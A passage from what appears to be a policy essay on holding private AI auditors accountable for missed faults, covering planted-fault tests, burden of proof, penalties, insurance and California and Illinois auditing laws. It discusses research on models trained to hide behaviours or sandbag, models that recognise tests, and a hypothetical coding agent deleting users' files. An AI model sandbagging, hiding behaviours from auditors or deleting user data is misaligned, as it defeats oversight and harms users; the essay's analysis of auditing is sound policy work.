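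A score of 12 out of 20 would not settle the question, because its uncertainty interval extends well above and below 50%. Low scores across the industry would be weaker evidence than high ones, because the regulators might all have tested in empty folders.

The regulator's own score matters less. If it found 19 of 20 planted deletions in the spring, its later miss was probably not due to general incompetence, but it might still have given this contract to its least experienced staff. If its file shows that it ran 1,900 tasks in empty folders, the good score should not excuse the miss. A regulator that found only 5 of 20 might have tested this agent with 4,000 realistic tasks and been unlucky. Its poor score would be a reason to review its licence, but would not make it culpable for this miss.

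### Whether planted faults are realistic

A regulator might be good at finding planted faults but poor at finding natural ones, because fine-tuning a model to behave badly may leave traces that ordinary training would not. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the numbers inside a model before and after fine-tuning, and finds that the changes behind an implanted behaviour are concentrated, which helps to isolate it. A regulator with both versions could use this to find the planted fault. The overseer could withhold the earlier version, but Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs may be easier to investigate anyway.

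Planting a fault can also make it unrealistically easy to find, because the model may disclose it when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour at first admitted to it in response to about 51% of test prompts. Further training reduced this to about 2%. If an overseer skipped this further training, its test would mainly measure whether regulators thought to ask the model about the fault.

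Planted-fault tests may also underestimate a regulator's ability to detect real faults. Taylor and colleagues say that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learned to do so by accident. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal its reasoning or might adapt to resist the testers. An overseer therefore cannot correct a planted-fault score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

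Planted faults may differ from natural ones. The overseer could reduce this problem by testing regulators with natural faults that developers have already found. Developers fix many faults before release, and a copy of the system saved just before a repair contains a real fault that few outsiders know about. The overseer could require developers to keep some of these copies for testing. These tests would still tend to make regulators look too good, because the faults that developers find are probably easier to detect than the ones they overlook.

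The 56-model experiment gives some reason to doubt that planted faults can rank regulators correctly when the rates themselves are wrong, since tools that helped with the easier models often did harm with the harder ones. The overseer should trust a ranking more if it stays the same across several ways of planting faults.

### Preparing for the test

Regulators will study whatever their licences depend on. If the overseer always plants the same fault, such as an AI that deletes files when a disk is nearly full, regulators will learn to test for it by filling disks and may neglect everything else. They could also learn to recognise signs that a fault was planted, and search for those instead of for unsafe behaviour.

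Some preparation is welcome, because a regulator that builds realistic workspaces to catch planted deletions will also find more deletions that nobody planted. The overseer could publish a few old faults for practice, then score regulators on kinds of fault not in the practice set. It could pay outside researchers to invent these new faults, and retire each one once several regulators have seen it. Replacing faults would make scores harder to compare over time, because next year's faults might be more difficult to detect than this year's.

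Covert tests are the best protection against regulators trying harder when they know they are being tested, but they would be hard to keep secret in a market with five regulators and a handful of leading developers. An unusual contract or a strangely cooperative customer might give the test away. Secrecy works if a regulator behaves well because any contract could be a test, but a regulator that could reliably spot the tests could pass by being careful only during them.

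### New systems and old faults

A good score also goes out of date. The studies by Taylor et al. and Sheshadri et al. both relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that was far behind the leading systems by 2026. A regulator that can find a hidden habit in that model may be unable to find one in a system that can recognise a test or work unsupervised for a day. The overseer should plant new faults in recent systems and give every score an expiry date.

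Old faults are still useful for identifying bad regulators. A regulator that cannot find last year's deletions in last year's agent is unlikely to do better with a newer agent, so failing an old test is stronger evidence of a regulator's ability than passing it.

Some dangers are too serious to plant. An overseer could not responsibly train a model to help make biological weapons and then send copies to five companies. It could instead train a model to hide its skill at an ordinary subject, such as chemistry homework, and see which regulators uncovered it. That would test whether they could get a model to reveal a hidden ability, but not whether they would recognise dangerous biological advice. To test that, the overseer could have the regulators' specialists sort a written set of harmless and dangerous answers under tight security.

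## Who decides, who must prove it, and what the penalty is

An overseer that has tested its regulators with planted faults will know roughly how good each one is at finding them. It still needs a procedure for deciding whether a particular miss was culpable and what to do about it. California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither state made it an offence for an auditor to overlook a fault it should have found.

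### How a case begins

A user who has lost a folder will probably be the first to notice the coding agent's deletions. She will complain to the developer, which may be the only company that can see dozens of similar complaints a day. The developer has little reason to pass them on, since it could lose its approval. The overseer therefore needs a rule requiring developers to report harm.

Illinois has a reporting rule for much larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The incident must involve death, injury, a catastrophe (more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage), or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The coding agent could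 delete files for years without meeting that definition. To learn about ordinary misses, an overseer would need a lower reporting threshold, such as 30 similar complaints about an approved system.

Under a law that Governor Newsom signed in September, California will rely on complaints about the auditor (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). By 2029, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a website where anyone can report misconduct by an AI auditor, and auditors may not punish employees who use it. Employees are likely to be the best informants because testers, unlike users, know whether the tasks took place in empty folders.

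A regulator may also discover its own miss, perhaps by rereading old records with a better grader. Suppose it would lose a payment of 100,000 dollars if the miss came to light, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the overseer will find out anyway. Staying silent then costs it 30,000 dollars on average, so it has a financial reason to confess only if confessing costs less than that. The overseer could let it keep 75,000 dollars if it confesses, so that confessing costs 25,000 dollars. Alternatively, the overseer could add a fine of 300,000 dollars for hiding a known miss. Silence would then cost 120,000 dollars on average, and the regulator would have a financial reason to confess even if it lost the whole payment. But a regulator that feared the fine might stop rereading its records, so letting it keep part of the payment would still be useful.

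### Records and access

Investigators need the developer's update history and its users' logs, as well as the stored model and the test records. The overseer must therefore have legal powers over the developer, even when it suspects only the regulator. The logs will contain users' private files, so investigators may have to read them on the developer's premises.

AB 1405 provides some of this. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, but nobody has to keep a copy of the model. If someone reports an auditor, the agency may obtain any information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the law.

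The Illinois law gives auditors good access but may leave them with poor records of what they saw. A developer must show its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site without taking notes or keeping copies. Those precautions make sense for a company whose files could help somebody build a weapon. But if the overseer later accused the auditor of ignoring a document, the auditor could not prove that it had never seen the document. The developer could solve this by keeping a sealed copy of everything it showed the auditor, with a log of which files the auditor opened.

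### Who has to prove what

When evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, careless regulators missed the 1-in-1,000 deletion fault about 90 times and careful ones about 122 times. Suppose crucial records are missing in a fifth of these cases and the overseer judges the rest correctly. About 18 careless regulators will escape the penalty if the overseer has to prove carelessness, whereas about 24 careful ones will lose their pay if regulators have to prove they were careful.

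That calculation assumes that records disappear at random. If missing records always led to an acquittal, careless regulators would deliberately lose theirs. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever controls the evidence. The overseer should have to show that the fault was present in the approved version, because the regulator may no longer have access to the agent. The regulator should then have to produce its records and explain its test. If it cannot, the overseer can presume that the undocumented work was inadequate.

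A regulator should not suffer because the developer lost the stored copy or refused to hand it over. The overseer could then penalise the developer and drop the case against the regulator. The overseer should also have to show that the omitted work would probably have revealed the fault, since it can order repeat tests and look up other regulators' scores.

It seems reasonable to take back a payment only if the regulator was more likely than not at fault, the usual standard in civil cases. A miss alone does not meet that standard. In the example, it raises the probability that a regulator is careless from 10% to just over 40%, so the overseer would need more evidence, such as a file full of empty folders.

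Revoking a licence can destroy a company, so it should require stronger evidence, which a series of misses can provide. If the same regulator tests two agents with the 1-in-1,000 fault and misses it both times, the probability that the regulator is careless rises to about 83%. An overseer might therefore be justified in reviewing the regulator's licence even though it could not prove carelessness in either case. The overseer would also have to count the faults the regulator caught, or any regulator that tests many agents would eventually look careless.

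### Who should judge

The overseer is the obvious judge because it wrote the standard, can compare regulators, and could probably reach a decision within months. But it chose to license this regulator, so a finding of incompetence would reflect badly on its own judgment. It may also have read a warning in the regulator's report and allowed the release anyway.

The FAA had this conflict after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because any criticism of Boeing's safety checks was also a criticism of the FAA's decision to delegate them. Delegation had also made the FAA dependent on Boeing for information. An AI overseer without its own technical staff would depend on the private regulator in much the same way, because it would have to ask the regulator whether the regulator's tests were adequate.

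Courts are more independent, and they can make a regulator compensate its victims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes the Consumer Attorneys of California, who argued that courts are already well equipped to decide whether a company acted reasonably. But a court has to wait for somebody to sue, and few people would go to court over one lost folder. Courts are also slow. The ruling against Colonial Bank's auditor came more than eight years after the bank failed. After a similar delay, the verdict on the coding agent's regulator would concern a kind of system that nobody used any more.

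A panel of rival regulators would understand the tests best, but its members would have mixed motives. They could win the accused regulator's customers if it lost its licence, but they might also want to protect lenient practices they shared with it, particularly if they expected to be accused themselves one day. Rivals would be more useful as blind testers who repeat the original test without knowing which regulator's approval they are checking.

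A no-fault accident investigator, like those who examine plane crashes, would look for causes and leave blame to others. Testers would probably speak more openly to someone who could not take away their employer's licence. The investigator could also criticise the overseer, which is unlikely to criticise itself. It would still have conflicts of interest, because there are few experts in AI testing and many have worked for a developer or a regulator. Somebody else would also have to decide the penalty.

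Dividing the work among three bodies would be sensible when the harm is serious. The investigator would establish whether the fault was present, what the records contained and what repeat tests found, and would give the overseer those facts but keep the interviews confidential. The overseer would then decide whether to take back the payment, and an independent tribunal would decide whether the regulator should lose its licence. When the harm is minor, such as a few deleted folders, this process would cost more than the harm, so the overseer could decide alone as long as the regulator could appeal.

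### Appeals

Before California's agency removes an auditor from its register under AB 1405, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Allowing a regulator to fix the problem makes sense when its licence is at stake, because a regulator that starts building realistic workspaces becomes a better regulator. But fixing the problem should not entitle it to keep its pay for a test it has already done badly.

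The agency will decide how an auditor can contest its removal, so it may hear complaints about its own decisions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce raised a related worry that a draft of California's other auditing law, SB 813, left the rules on evidence and court review unclear. An AI regulator should be able to appeal to somebody who did not license it. The appeal should mainly examine whether the overseer applied the standard in force on the approval date, since a completely new trial would create another opportunity for hindsight to influence the result.

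Someone also has to decide what the regulator may do during an appeal. A suspension that lasts through a two-year appeal would bankrupt most small firms, even if they eventually won. Letting a possibly incompetent regulator carry on as usual would be risky for the public. As a compromise, the regulator could keep working while a second team checks every new approval, and the overseer would pay for the checks if the appeal succeeds.

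### What each penalty can do

Taking back a payment is the quickest penalty, because the overseer does not have to calculate the harm. To make sure the money is still there, the overseer could hold each payment for a year. A year would have been long enough in the coding agent's case, where the deletions were discovered after six months. But a small nonprofit might have to borrow to pay its staff while it waited.

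Fines and damages can be much larger, but a regulator cannot lose more than it has. Suppose it must compensate users for every deletion fault it misses. In the earlier example, there was a 5% chance of a 1-in-1,000 fault that would do $10 million of harm, and 3,000 extra runs cost $30,000. The table shows how much a regulator with different levels of assets would save on average by paying for those runs.

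| Regulator's assets | Average saving from the extra runs | Cost of the extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 dollars | About 3,200 dollars | 30,000 dollars |
| 2 million dollars | About 12,800 dollars | 30,000 dollars |
| 10 million dollars | About 64,200 dollars | 30,000 dollars |

The runs are worth buying only for a regulator with more than about $4.7 million to lose. A regulator with less at stake would do better to skip them and risk bankruptcy, even if the overseer caught every miss.

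A rule that excuses careful regulators reduces this problem. Under the earlier cost comparison, about 3,900 runs were enough. The last 1,900 of those runs cost 19,000 dollars. Under such a rule, they would remove the regulator's liability altogether, so they would be worth buying for any regulator with more than about 2.8 million dollars, which is still a lot of money for a small firm.

Regulators could insure themselves against missed faults. An insurer that covered every missed deletion fault would need to charge about $68,000 per approval to a regulator that did 2,000 runs, and about $3,400 to one that did 5,000. Those premiums would give even a poor regulator a reason to test more. However, the insurer would have to check the quality of the tests as well as their number. If it charged every regulator the same premium, careful regulators would be paying for faults that careless ones missed.

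Suspending or revoking a licence can deter a regulator however little it has saved, but only if it wants to stay in business. A regulator that expects 200,000 dollars of profit a year for ten years could lose up to 2 million dollars, while one that plans to close soon has almost nothing to lose. Revoking a licence also leaves open whether the regulator's past approvals still stand. Retesting 30 approved systems with 2,000 runs each would cost 600,000 dollars, and rival regulators might not have enough staff to do it quickly.

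The credit rating agencies are the best-known example of an empty threat. Before the 2008 crisis, they gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed, and the sellers paid for those ratings. The agencies kept their official approval because too many financial rules depended on their ratings. An AI overseer could avoid some of this problem by suspending a regulator only from the work it does badly, such as testing coding agents, or by barring it from taking new customers. It should also keep other laws from depending on the approval of one particular firm.

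Overseers could also excuse everything short of gross negligence. Under European Union law, investors can win claims against credit rating agencies only if the agency acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A similar rule would penalize an AI regulator for ignoring a deletion that a tester had flagged, and perhaps for running 1,900 of 2,000 tasks in empty folders. It would probably excuse a regulator that stopped at 2,000 realistic tasks when it should have run nearly 4,000. The rule seems too lenient when the penalty is returning a payment, since many careless regulators would keep their money. It is more reasonable when the penalty is damages that could bankrupt a regulator, because competent firms may refuse to enter the market if an ordinary mistake could ruin them.

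### What California has enacted

California's SB 813 comes closest to licensing private AI regulators. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text. The state will designate qualified AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write most of the rules.

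Those rules must include procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation. The agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. It must also consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the auditor, but missing a fault is not itself one of the listed factors.

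The agency would probably treat a bad miss as a competence issue. It could argue that running 1,900 tasks in empty folders calls a regulator's competence into question whether or not the agent ever deletes anything. Judging the testing rather than the outcome would protect a careful but unlucky regulator and let the agency act before any harm occurred. But the bar for calling competence into question is low, and after a famous disaster the miss itself might seem enough to meet it.

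SB 813 does not make anyone liable solely for failing to follow one of the state's standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with those standards is relevant but not conclusive. The coding agent's developer could therefore point to the agent's approval, and its users could reply that the test took place in empty folders. Ordinary negligence law would determine whether the users could also sue the regulator.

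The first version of the bill gave developers much more protection. It would have let the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers, and developers of certified systems would have had a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The Senate committee objected that certified companies would have little reason to keep looking for dangers. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious problems with its certified self-driving cars and sends them out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer.

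McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could try to disprove. Victims would still have had to begin by challenging a test whose records they had never seen. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), later versions dropped the presumption and moved the scheme from the Attorney General to a new commission, and then to the Government Operations Agency.

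The early draft was harsher on certifiers. It would have let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if any system it had certified caused "significant harm", even if no test could have predicted the harm. This threat might not have been very credible, because the Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organisations could qualify, including itself.

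### Whether California would allow a clawback

SB 813 directs the agency to consider whether an auditor keeps its finances from affecting its judgment. An auditor may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but may not agree to any payment that depends on the results of the assessment. This ban is clearly meant to stop developers from paying extra for a clean report. It would probably also prevent a developer from offering a bounty, since a bounty would depend on the results too.

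It is less clear whether the ban would cover a vigilant incentive, the payment that a government takes back after a culpable miss. The regulator receives this payment whether or not it approves the system, and loses it only if somebody later finds that the regulator tested badly. But a regulator that refuses approval is much less likely to lose the payment, so the payment depends partly on the result.

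The ban appears in a sentence about payments from the company under assessment, which suggests that it would not apply to money from the state. A legislature could remove the doubt by exempting state payments, or by taking the money back for careless testing regardless of the result. The equivalent ban in Illinois applies only to what a developer pays, so it would not cover state payments. Neither law yet provides for the state to pay auditors, so the question is hypothetical for now.

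### AB 1405, Illinois and the federal draft

From 2029, AB 1405 will require anybody who audits an AI company's controls for complying with California law to register. This requirement may not cover the coding agent's regulator, which tested how the agent behaved. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are an exception because their state licensing board investigates their violations, so two auditors that made the same mistake could face different investigators.

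AB 1405 requires competent staff and a report that describes any important gaps in the audit, so an auditor that accepted too little access would have to report it. But auditors have to follow "widely recognized industry standards" only where suitable ones exist. If the whole industry tested in empty folders, an auditor that did the same could argue that it had complied with the law.

Running the register could be expensive. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency recover reasonable costs through registration fees. If 20 auditors split $5 million equally, each would owe $250,000 a year, which would drive away many of the small firms that a competitive market needs.

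Illinois has gone further by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The audits start in 2028 and check whether a developer has written and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which an auditor could do without testing the model.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
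|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, once a year |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | Loss of state designation | Loss of registration, referral to the Attorney General | None |
| Fines for developers | None | None | Up to 1 million dollars, then up to 3 million per violation |
| Can victims sue under the law? | It creates no liability solely for breaching a standard | It does not provide for this | No |

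Under the Illinois law, only the state's Attorney General can seek fines, which apply to developers that skip the audit, fail to report an incident or break their own safety plan. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that overlooks all of these failures, although the auditor might lose customers or face a claim under other laws.

Two members of Congress published a draft of a national scheme, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. A federal centre would license private auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire one twice a year. According to the Assembly committee, the centre could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence for failing to comply with the act. Like the two states, the draft would punish breaches of the rules, and the centre would decide whether carelessly missing unsafe behaviour counted as a breach.

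Some of the demand for tougher treatment of auditors comes from the technology industry. In a letter about AB 1405 that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups said auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. They also described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", which is a reason to introduce large penalties gradually.

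### Making insurers pay instead

A government could avoid most of these arguments by making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, whether or not they had been careless, and requiring them to buy insurance. The coding agent's insurer would then compensate everyone who lost files, and nobody would have to decide whether a tester should have found the fault.

The insurer would have a strong reason to test well. In the 10-million-dollar example, the 3,000 extra runs would save it more than they cost, so it would pay for them without a government order. It would also want the developer to fix faults after release. Unavoidable misses would be less of a problem for the insurer than for a private regulator under a harsh rule, because the insurer would include their cost in its premiums. A large insurer could also afford to pay 10 million dollars, which many regulators could not.

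Supporters of regulatory markets have a good reply when the possible harm is enormous. Catastrophes under the Illinois law can include those that cause more than a billion dollars of damage. If a policy covered 500 million dollars and an AI system did 50 billion dollars of damage, the insurer would pay 1% of the loss. It would have only a hundredth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent the disaster, and most of the victims' losses would remain unpaid. A government can instead refuse to allow a system's release without high confidence that it will not help build a biological weapon.

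Insurance also works poorly when nobody can trace the harm. An agent that leaves security holes in programs might cause thousands of break-ins that no victim connects to it. The insurer would pay nothing for these break-ins, so it would have little reason to look for them. Hadfield and Clark want the government to decide what regulation must achieve, which could include preventing harms that rarely lead to a successful claim.

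Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and a new kind of AI system has none. An insurer might set its price too low in order to win business, just as a private regulator might lower its standards to win customers, or so high that small developers could not afford a policy. Planted faults and random re-examination would help insurers choose a price, but an overseer is better placed than an insurer to organise them for the whole market.

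Insurance would not entirely remove the question of what a tester should have detected. If the insurer hired an outside company to test the coding agent and that company used empty folders, the insurer would want its money back. The two companies could at least set the standard in their contract, for example by requiring 3,000 realistic tasks and letting the insurer inspect the records.

There is a good case for requiring insurance against lost files and other harms that people can trace and afford to insure, with private regulators supplying the tests. But where the harm could exceed what any insurer can pay, the government would still need licensed regulators and a way to judge them.
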